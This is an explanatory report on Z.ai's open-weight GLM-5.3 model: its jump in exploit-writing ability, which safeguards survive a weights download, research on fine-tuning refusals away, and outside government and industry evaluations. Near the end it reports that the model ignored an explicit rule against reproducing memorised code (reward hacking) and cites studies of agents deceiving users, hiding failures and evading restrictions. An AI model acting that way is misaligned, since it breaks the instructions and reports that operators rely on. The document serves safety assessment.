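Z.ai used the word "emergent" in the title of its launch post. Because the company had trained the model on security tasks, the word can only be a claim that the model's abilities went beyond what Z.ai had forecast. Z.ai has not published that forecast, but its earlier scores show the evidence it could base one on.

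CyberGym scores rose with each model. The leaderboard scores that noze lists are 23.5% for GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1, and Z.ai's figures are 77.2% for GLM-5.2 and 84.5% for GLM-5.3. The latest gain was the smallest, although there was also less room left to improve.

The ExploitGym results give the claim more support, but not a lot. With a two-hour limit, GLM-5.1 had 4 successes, GLM-5.2 had 29 and GLM-5.3 had 105. The GLM-5.1 figure comes from the ExploitGym paper and is based on a slightly larger set of tasks. The rise to 105 was much larger in absolute terms, but the earlier rise was proportionally larger, at about sevenfold compared with less than fourfold. Anyone at Z.ai who had seen both earlier results would have had reason to expect another large increase. It is unknown whether anyone had, because Z.ai may have tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitGym only when it prepared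 the August table.

Other developers had also publicly reported abrupt jumps in exploit skills. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero at developing exploits on its own and that Mythos Preview was "in a different league". On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 had 15 successes and Mythos Preview had 157. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. By August, it was well known that exploit skills could rise abruptly from one model to the next. Z.ai could still have been surprised by the timing, since knowing that such jumps happen does not let a developer predict which training run will produce one.

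Z.ai also had little commercial reason to play down how quickly the model learned, because saying so was good advertising to security teams. KrASIA quotes the company's co-founder Tang Jie calling the model "ready for cyber defense".

### How more training on the same base could do this

GLM-5.3 improved greatly even though Z.ai had not changed the base model. The base model had already been trained on a great deal of code and writing about code, very likely including published accounts of how people exploit memory errors, but it did not use that knowledge reliably over a long task. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this, since even one success in fifty attempts gives the training something to reinforce, and a computer can check for a crash or a captured flag as easily as it tests other software.

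Small gains in reliability then compound. Suppose an exploit takes five steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 51% of the time, it completes about 3.5% of its exploits. If training raises that rate to 66%, it completes about 12.5%. These results are close to the shares of ExploitGym tasks that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 solved in two hours, 3.3% and 12.1%. This is only an illustration, because real exploits do not divide so neatly and a model can retry a step, but it shows how a moderate improvement in each step can more than triple the number of finished attacks. It also fits Z.ai's observation that the gains were largest at the later stages, where more steps have to go right.

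Broader training probably contributed too, alongside the security practice. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in longer and more varied task environments than its predecessor, according to Baptista and Chen. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that many of these were synthetic, meaning generated for training. Much of the work of writing an exploit is ordinary programming, such as compiling code, running it, reading the error and looking at memory in a debugger. GLM-5.3 also improved sharply at such work. Its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 4.6% to 28.3%.

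An ability to keep making progress for longer seems to explain less of GLM-5.3's advantage. With the extra four hours on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 went from 105 to 130, a smaller proportional gain than GLM-5.2's, from 29 to 39. If that ability were its main advantage, GLM-5.3 should have had the larger proportional gain.

Some of the improvement could also come from familiarity with the test material. The bugs in all three benchmarks are public, and Z.ai does not say whether it excluded them, or the projects they come from, from its practice tasks. The Decoder notes that ExploitBench's researchers acknowledge this risk, although their set includes bugs with no public exploit. Most ExploitGym tasks have no published solution, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole jump on that benchmark.

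Z.ai could separate these causes by repeating the post-training without the security tasks and running the benchmarks again. It has not published such a comparison. If the exploit scores still doubled, "emergent" would be a fair description, and every company that trains a strong coding model would have to expect the same side effect. If most of the gain disappeared, Z.ai could have avoided much of the problem by leaving the security tasks out.

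## Which safeguards still work after a model is downloaded?

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said when it launched GLM-5.3 that the model's safeguards included systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training that teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these three, only the training comes with a download, because its effects are in the weights.

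| Layer | Where it runs | On Z.ai's servers | On someone else's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of requests | Software beside the model | Z.ai can block requests and adjust the filter at any time | Absent unless the new host installs a filter |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Logs and review systems | Z.ai can spot a pattern and close the account | Absent unless the new host keeps and checks logs |
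| Training to refuse | The weights | Works, and Z.ai can replace the model if it fails | Works until someone retrains the model |

### The two layers that stay behind

Anthropic's account of how it screens security requests to Fable 5 illustrates what a downloaded model lacks. Separate AI systems called classifiers run alongside the model and sort these requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Anthropic also blocks many borderline requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which causes more false alarms for honest users. Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin without retraining the model.

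Anthropic classifies writing exploits as high-risk dual use, where professionals differ from criminals in who they are and whether the system's owner has given them permission. A company that hosts a model can check this, at least roughly, by verifying its customers. With a downloaded model, the only evidence available is the text of the request, and anyone can type that they have permission.

Z.ai's trusted access programme has the same limit, because everyone who downloads the weights also gets any sensitive functions they contain.

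Monitoring can catch long attacks that screening misses, because each step may look like ordinary system administration, but someone has to keep records and act on them. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) points out that organisations running a downloaded model must handle access control, logging and monitoring themselves. A bank that installs GLM-5.3 for its programmers will probably do some of this, but an attacker has no reason to. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists software for running the model locally but doesn't recommend a filter to go with it.

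### Refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse by including harmful requests in post-training and rewarding the model for declining them. This is fairly cheap, and every copy of the model has the training from the first day. The main drawback is that the model also refuses some requests from defenders.

Refusals do not last long once someone tries to remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing post-training safeguards have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples, and building a model takes many thousands of steps. To explain this, the paper quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that this kind of retraining usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact.

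In a test, OpenAI made a copy of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, that refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as the original on general benchmarks (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Many attackers would not need to do this work themselves, because other people have already posted "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

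Resistance to retraining is different from resistance to trick prompts. NIST, the US standards institute that CAISI belongs to, found that GLM-5.2 might resist trick prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. That result applies to the weights as Z.ai published them. Such resistance is still useful because plenty of people will give up after a refusal or two, and many companies build products on a model without changing it.

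### Training against tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that are harder to train away. In circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, the developer trains the model on harmful and harmless material so that harmful material scrambles the model's internal signals while harmless material produces the same signals as before. Some researchers add latent adversarial training. They disturb the internal signals in ways that tend to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and train the model to behave properly anyway.

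Existing tamper-resistant techniques work quite well on an unaltered model, but O'Brien and colleagues report that retraining can consistently undo them within several hundred steps. Some also damage the model. They did not test TAR, a well-known method, because it was expensive and delicate to run. Earlier tests had found that TAR made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, and that it also struggled to resist retraining.

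The methods are hard to rank because researchers have usually tested them with different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests, covering nine kinds of tampering and 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. It also covers well-intentioned retraining, since a customer who adapts a model to an ordinary task can weaken its safeguards by accident.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

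A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removing text about dual-use biology from the training data of some of them.

Their filter had two stages. A simple program searched every document for words on a blocklist and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total. A small language model then checked the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, about 8% of those in the main stage of training.

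Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated skills. When they tried to train the material back in, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The post-training defences in the comparison lasted less than a tenth as long.

Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard built into a model's weights that anyone has shown so far. But the researchers retrained the filtered models on only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training used, and an attacker with enough time and money could go further. The models could also use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. None of the defences in the study, alone or combined, held up against the strongest attacks. The models tested were also less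 than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3.

Removing only part of the material may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and was trained without that cut. Half of a large dataset is probably still plenty to learn from.

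Hacking knowledge should be harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology. Many of the dangerous facts about a virus appear in a recognisable set of documents. Much of exploit writing is ordinary programming, which the developer of a coding model wants to keep, and an agent with internet access can look up much of the rest.

### Moonshot's comparison

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried removing hacking material from a coding model and published the effect. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the two models are related much as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 are.

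Moonshot's model had also become steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training increased. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security tasks in reinforcement learning and security-related text in mid-training, a stage between basic training and post-training. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

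It then compared that version with one that had kept the security material. The test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with standard defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3 and for an open model from DeepSeek.

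| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is inferred from the four percentages, which all match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. The test therefore probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it had 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the material removed, which could easily be chance. The ten-task gap between Kimi K3 and the released K3.1 Pro is much harder to explain by chance.

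Allowing three attempts probably makes the effect of the removal look smaller than it was. If every task were equally hard, a model that solved 90.5% of tasks within three attempts would solve about 54% on a single attempt (1 − 0.457³ ≈ 0.905), and one that solved 81.0% would solve about 42%. On that assumption, the removal reduced the model's success rate per attempt by about a fifth. The difference would be smaller for an attacker who can keep trying.

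Most of the new skill survived the removal of the security material. K3.1 Pro trained with that material scored 57 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and removing it reduced that gain by fewer than ten points. The rest must have come from general coding practice, knowledge already in K3, or security material that Moonshot failed to catch. O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch, whereas Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training, and its base model had very likely been trained on a lot of text about security.

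Moonshot removed the security tasks it had identified, and its model's exploit score still more than doubled. This is the closest available thing to a test of whether GLM-5.3's skill was "emergent". Although the test was small and used a different model, it gives some support to Z.ai's claim that hacking skill can grow faster than a developer intends. It also suggests that Z.ai could not have avoided most of the problem just by leaving out its security tasks.

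Removing the security material seems to have reduced ordinary programming skill only modestly. The released K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Without a score for the version that kept the material, we can't tell how much higher K3.1 Pro might have scored. The removal also weakens the model's exploit skills for defenders as well as attackers.

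Moonshot's tasks were probably easier than the 41 browser bugs in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but it never managed to run code of its choosing when American and British government evaluators tested it on ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. K3.1 Pro's 81% score therefore doesn't mean that it can break into four out of five well-defended programs.

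Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model harmless, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, but this comparison is weak because people can use those models only through their developers' filters. The comparison with DeepSeek's open model is more useful. On Moonshot's test, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from slightly above that model to slightly below it, so an attacker who could already run DeepSeek's model would have gained little. However, each of those gaps may be only a single task.

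### Testing the worst case before release

If people can train away a model's refusals, a developer that tests only the release version may badly underestimate what the model can do. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while a copy that OpenAI had retrained scored above the human expert baseline.

OpenAI made that copy to estimate the worst case before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they retrained the model to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They published the results but not the retrained weights.

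For hacking, the researchers trained the model on school- and university-level capture-the-flag contests, in which players hunt for a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym. They tested it on professional contests and five simulated networks.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. That level covers abilities that would significantly strengthen existing ways of causing severe harm. The retrained gpt-oss performed below o3 overall. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish.

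The researchers also asked how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. They did not retrain the other models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

This kind of test has two weaknesses. It covers only the attacks reviewers try with current methods, while people may keep the weights for years and train them with better methods later. It also needs a threshold above which the weights are too dangerous to release. OpenAI had one, and gpt-oss fell below it. GLM-5.3 was a harder case because it scored above Claude Opus 4.8 on all three of Z.ai's cyber benchmarks before anyone tried to make it more dangerous. A worst-case test could only have confirmed or raised those scores, and Z.ai would then have had to choose a threshold.

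A review can also measure how far a model gets with each attack. Z.ai did not publish this breakdown for GLM-5.3, but NIST measured it for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32%, entirely from stages before the last one, in which a model runs its own code. With their safeguards off, the most capable closed models reached the last stage on an average of 20 of the 41 bugs.

### What two weeks could change

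Two weeks is long enough to adjust filters, improve monitoring and let security partners look for ways around both, but that work protects only the hosted service. Z.ai also had time for another round of refusal training. Downloaded copies would keep that training, but it would mainly stop people who don't know how to remove it or where to find a copy without it.

The delay is almost certainly too short for Z.ai to filter the base model's training data and retrain from scratch. GLM-5's base model was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Retraining would also have come too late to keep the old base model out of circulation, because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights in June.

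Repeating the post-training without the security tasks would have been a smaller job, but still a big one. GLM-5.3 appeared 59 days after GLM-5.2's weights, and Z.ai may have spent most of that time training it. If Moonshot's result applies here, much of the hacking skill would have come back anyway. Z.ai could instead have published a copy saved earlier in post-training, when the model was less skilled at hacking, but that copy would have lacked some of the coding gains that were the main reason to release a new model.

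A worst-case test would have been a better use of the time. Z.ai already had the training system and the practice tasks, and could have rerun its three cyber benchmarks on a copy of the model that no longer refused. Z.ai would then have known more about what it was publishing while it could still hold the weights back, though the test would not have made GLM-5.3 safer. The company has not said whether it ran such a test.

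## What did outside testers find in GLM-5.3?

Once Z.ai published the weights, outsiders no longer had to rely on the company's launch figures. Between mid-September and the end of October 2026, two government institutes, a security firm and one of Z.ai's competitors published tests of GLM-5.3. They largely confirmed the hacking ability Z.ai had reported, and they found little in the model to stop an attacker from using it.

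CAISI was the first outside tester to report, on 17 September. It judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity released so far and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The most detailed public results came from Japan six weeks later, and they nearly came out the opposite way.

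### Japan's two measurements

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, ran ExploitBench, the set of 41 known bugs in Chrome's V8 engine. The institute gave each model one attempt per bug, with up to 300 turns. On the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 and earned points on 9 bugs, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, averaged 2.80 and earned points on 37. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes what the institute did next.

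The testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 never called the grading tool, which models use to submit exploits, on 32 of the 41 bugs. It called the tool 19 times in all. A model that writes an exploit but never submits it scores nothing. The logs contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of the exchanges.

The problem was in the harness, the software that passes the task and tool output to the model. The institute changed three settings so that the harness sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each new input, kept the reasoning it received in the context, and explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. A language model carries nothing over between turns except the text it receives, so before the change GLM-5.3 had probably been starting most turns without its reasoning for the previous step.

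With the new settings, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every bug. Its calls to the grading tool rose to 181 and its average score rose to 8.34, nearly 14 times the first result. GLM-5.2's score rose only from 2.80 to 3.37 with the same changes. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it could not tell which one raised the scores.

An earlier American test suggests that the corrected set-up was sound. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 21.4% of the available points on ExploitBench, using Z.ai's recommended settings and with its reasoning preserved. Japan's figure for GLM-5.2 was 17.5% before the correction and 21.0% after it.

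| Model | Average (of 16) | Bugs with memory control inside V8's sandbox or better | Bugs with control of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 31 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 19 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 5 | 0 |

Z.ai had published only an average score for this test, so readers could not tell how often GLM-5.3 completes an attack. In testing in Japan, the model took control of the program on 8 of the 41 bugs, and on 7 of those it ran code of its own choosing. Those seven exploits each earned the full 16 points and together made up about a third of its total score. The rest came from partial progress on many other bugs.

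GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight bugs, which is a bigger change than the rise in the average. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that NIST had placed ahead of GLM-5.2, reached that level on none. GLM-5.3's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is a little less certain, because the institute did not rerun Opus 4.8 with the new settings. But even CAISI's higher July score for Opus 4.8, equivalent to 6.1 points, is well below GLM-5.3's 8.34.

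The institute warned that the eight successes do not amount to eight ways to break into a real computer. Its test runs V8 alone, while a complete browser has further protections, including an outer sandbox that confines each process. An attacker who controls V8 would still have to escape that sandbox to reach the operating system. The bugs are also public, so they may have been in the model's training data. The grading program confirms what an exploit did, but not which flaw it used.

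The institute also warned that failing to find an ability in a test doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because people who download a model can change its tools, its settings and the information it gets. The institute's own first run illustrates this.

### How the number of attempts changes a score

Three organisations have published ExploitBench averages for GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞 gives the figures from Z.ai and CAISI alongside the Japanese one.

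| Tester | Attempts per bug | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | three, with the points pooled | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| CAISI, July | probably three, averaged | 3.4 | not yet released |
| CAISI, September | three, with the best one counted | – | about 9.8 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | one | 3.4 | 8.3 |

All three found that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. They agree less on its exact score, partly because they counted attempts differently. The same model will score higher if it gets three tries at each bug and the best one counts than if it gets only one.

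CAISI's July figures look like averages, not best results. Three attempts at 41 bugs with 16 points each make 1,968 possible points. If each point counts as an independent trial, the standard error of Mythos Preview's 57.2% should be

√(0.572 × 0.428 / 1,968) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points, which is the margin CAISI gives. Its September figure for GLM-5.3 works out at 61%. Someone who put the two side by side could easily conclude that GLM-5.3 had overtaken Mythos Preview, when the September score had the advantage of counting only the best of three attempts.

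The number of attempts does not fully explain why CAISI's score was higher than Z.ai's. Z.ai also ran each bug three times, and pooling the points from three runs gives at least as high a score as taking the best run. Chance and the harness may each account for some of the difference. In July CAISI used its own version of ExploitBench with an option called AutoNudge, which, judging by its name, prompts a model to continue after it stops. If CAISI used it again in September, it would have helped GLM-5.3 with stopping, the problem in Japan's first run.

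### Anthropic's comparison with its own model

On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April and released only to selected defenders. Each model made 410 attempts on ExploitBench, presumably ten per bug. GLM-5.3 produced a working browser exploit in 50 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%).

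The 1.5-percentage-point gap is too small to rank the two models, because its standard error is about 2.3 points if the attempts are independent. The Japanese result is also consistent with a 12% success rate per attempt. At that rate, one pass through the 41 bugs should produce about five working exploits, and GLM-5.3 produced seven in Japan.

The totals do not show how many different bugs the model can exploit. Fifty successes could mean five bugs exploited on every attempt, or 25 bugs exploited twice each. An attacker who can keep trying would much prefer the second, because a model that succeeds on a bug one time in five has about an 89% chance of exploiting it at least once in ten attempts. Extra attempts on a bug the model can never exploit would only add to the attacker's costs.

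Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its business depends on customers paying for closed models when cheaper open-weight ones exist. It had also defended its decision to restrict Mythos Preview by predicting that other developers would soon have similar models, so a strong result for GLM-5.3 supports its earlier judgement. These are reasons to be wary of how Anthropic interprets the results, but weaker reasons to doubt the capability figures, because CAISI, the Japanese institute and Z.ai all found a similar level of skill. The comparison isn't especially flattering to Anthropic either, since a company whose models anyone can download had come close to matching a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

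Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. Its successor, Mythos 5, was well ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench even in Z.ai's own table. Fasano and colleagues therefore showed that an open-weight model had caught up with the best closed models of April, not those of September.

### What an exploit costs

The Japanese institute estimated that the model's run through ExploitBench would cost $679.28 at Z.ai's prices, or $16.57 per bug. The run took 74 hours and 28 minutes, or about 1 hour and 49 minutes per bug. GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight bugs, so the estimated cost was about $85 per success, including failed attempts.

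On the 40 bugs where the institute could compare all three models, GLM-5.3 used the most tokens to reach the first stage, an average of 11.3 million. It still cost less than Opus 4.8, at $3.70 compared with $7.26, because its price per token was lower.

Anthropic also tested the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which built a reliable Chrome exploit for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026). The source is weak because AI agents wrote this French summary from an article in The Decoder and nobody read it before publication. If the figure covers only the successful run, the true cost per exploit is higher, as the Japanese totals show.

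Z.ai had released Flash without a safety delay, and it runs on much cheaper hardware. If Anthropic's Flash result holds up, Z.ai delayed only one of two models that can write a browser exploit.

### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit is usually only one part of a break-in. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on the later parts with CyScenarioBench, its set of simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each stage of an attack depends on the one before, and the model has to choose a route, coordinate the steps and recover when something fails. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular used the weights as Z.ai officially released them.

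GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once. In those three, it started from a foothold in one application, reached internal services, built alternative connections through the network and ran operations on several machines. It also automated remote desktop sessions, and wrote and repaired scripts to extract the target data.

Irregular had not recorded a stronger result than GLM-5.3's for an open-weight model. It had seen the same abilities earlier in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By October, the best closed models were well beyond that level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, AsiaOne reports, although the two sets of tests were not identical.

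With only 13 scenarios, one more success would have raised the result from 23% to 31%. Counting success "at least once" is also a generous standard for a defender's purposes, though perhaps not for an attacker's. An attacker who targets many companies can tolerate failing at most of them, but one who wants to get into a particular network may get only one try before the victim notices.

ExploitBench and CyScenarioBench measure different skills. On both, GLM-5.3 completes a minority of the hardest tasks, which earlier open-weight models could not do, but it remains clearly behind the best closed models.

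### How many months behind?

Testers often express such a gap in months, which is easier to grasp than a score but not very precise. CAISI estimated the gap for GLM-5.3 at about four months. Four months before August is April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so CAISI's and Anthropic's assessments of GLM-5.3 roughly agree.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models but finds a longer lag behind closed ones. On Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks, GLM-5.3 scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

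The two estimates use different sets of tests, and uneven progress may widen the difference between them. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. A model that scores slightly below those two is matched with a closed model from before the jump, so a small difference in score can become a difference of two or three months.

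CAISI arrives at such dates by estimating how hard each task is from which models solve it, then placing every model on a single scale of ability. A model 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. In July CAISI used this method to combine ExploitBench with a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges and two older benchmarks, and found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

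AISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. It found the model on par with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on another measure, a lag of four to seven months.

GLM-5.3 therefore doubled its predecessor's exploit score without clearly reducing how many months it trailed closed models, because they had been improving just as fast. Defenders also need to consider how capable the model is, since an open-weight model four months behind was much less of a threat when the closed models it had caught up with could not write a browser exploit.

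### Answers from memory

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities that the researchers had planted in open-source programs. They then used an AI agent to help review records of successful runs and see how the model had found the flaws. In about 80% of the runs they reviewed, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result.

This works because popular open-source code appears in the training data. A model that has memorized the original version of a file can compare it with the altered one and look at what changed. This skill doesn't help much with an unknown flaw in a real program, because the memorized version contains the same flaw.

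In some runs the remembered code provided an early clue, and in others it supported something the model had already found, so the 80% figure does not mean that four out of five successes were worthless. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code. Cutting off internet access, as Z.ai did for its own benchmarks, does not prevent this, because the code is in the weights.

CAISI had found a related pattern in GLM-5.2. Z.ai described that model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test. One obvious possible explanation is that the model was more familiar with public material, though there could be others.

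GLM-5.3's scores for finding flaws therefore deserve more caution than its scores for exploiting them. Remembering published bugs can help with both, since the V8 bugs are public too. But an exploit has to run and do what the task requires, and in the tests in Japan a program confirmed that it did. A working exploit is just as useful to an attacker even if the model had read about similar bugs.

### What the model refuses

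CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 provides a baseline for refusals. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, which covered things like planning an attack, developing malicious code, sabotage and evading defences. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known trick prompts, and its answers often became less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench. The model refused none of them and worked on the exploits for as long as the test allowed. Its refusals evidently depended more on whether a request stated a criminal purpose than on the technical work involved.

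CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so these results show only what the model itself refuses, not what Z.ai's filters might block. CAISI left the trained refusals in place, but people can remove them, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Irregular gave the published GLM-5.3 model 13 offensive scenarios, and it refused none. Fasano and colleagues judged the model's safeguards weak because simple techniques usually got past them in simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Those Claude models run behind Anthropic's filters, so part of the difference comes from open weights in general rather than GLM-5.3 in particular. Irregular's result also suggests weak safeguards, and it doesn't rely on a comparison with Claude.

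These tests give the first outside evidence of what Z.ai's two weeks of hardening did to the weights. The exploit scores outsiders measured after the release are close to or above Z.ai's launch-day figure, so there is no sign that hardening made the model worse at writing exploits. It also did not make the model refuse offensive work. Hardening may have made the model more likely to refuse openly malicious requests, which CAISI could check by repeating its 30 questions, but GLM-5.2 had already refused most of those.

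### Whether it follows instructions

In a separate test, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory. The model still repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. It had done the same in the earlier test, where no rule prohibited it.

The researchers called this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a good score while ignoring a condition attached to the result. Reinforcement learning can encourage this if the automatic check covers only the answer. A run that broke the rules and got the right answer then earns the same reward as one that followed them, and training makes both more likely.

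A security team that uses GLM-5.3 for defence might tell it to examine a server without changing anything on it, and would need to know that it will comply. Irregular advised such users to test how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its results.

Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings, AsiaOne reports. Other developers' models have the same problem. In September, Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models had deceived users, hidden failures or tried to get around restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies had.

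## What could defenders do with two weeks?

Z.ai's delay gave defenders two weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3 and run it without the company's filters. The time was useful only if they could find flaws, fix them and get the fixes onto people's machines by 28 August.

### The case for a head start

Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a program. If the program's developers run the model first and fix 80 of them, an attacker who runs it later can find only the other 20. Anthropic acted on this reasoning when it gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which started on 7 April 2026 (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Similarly, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the months by which open-weight models trail closed ones as time for defenders with access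 to the closed models to prepare.

This assumes that attackers would find largely the same flaws. Lang (2026), who works at the Linux company Red Hat, argued this in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an email to a public security mailing list. Lang wanted people to treat any flaw that a language model finds as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Anthropic's records provide a little evidence for this. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

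If Lang is right, defenders who search early can remove the flaws that attackers would have found. But finding flaws protects nobody until they are fixed, since attackers with a comparable model can soon find much the same ones. The programming blog jyn.dev made this point after Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, saying that finding flaws had become easy and the hard part was getting the fixes installed.

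### What Z.ai offered defenders

Z.ai announced several defensive programmes along with the model. Baptista and Chen report that one of them, Open Source Shield, would audit selected open-source projects, provide access to the model for defensive work and add code auditing to ZCode. Z.ai also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code repositories for vulnerabilities, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Anthropic started a similar free service for open-source projects eight weeks later.

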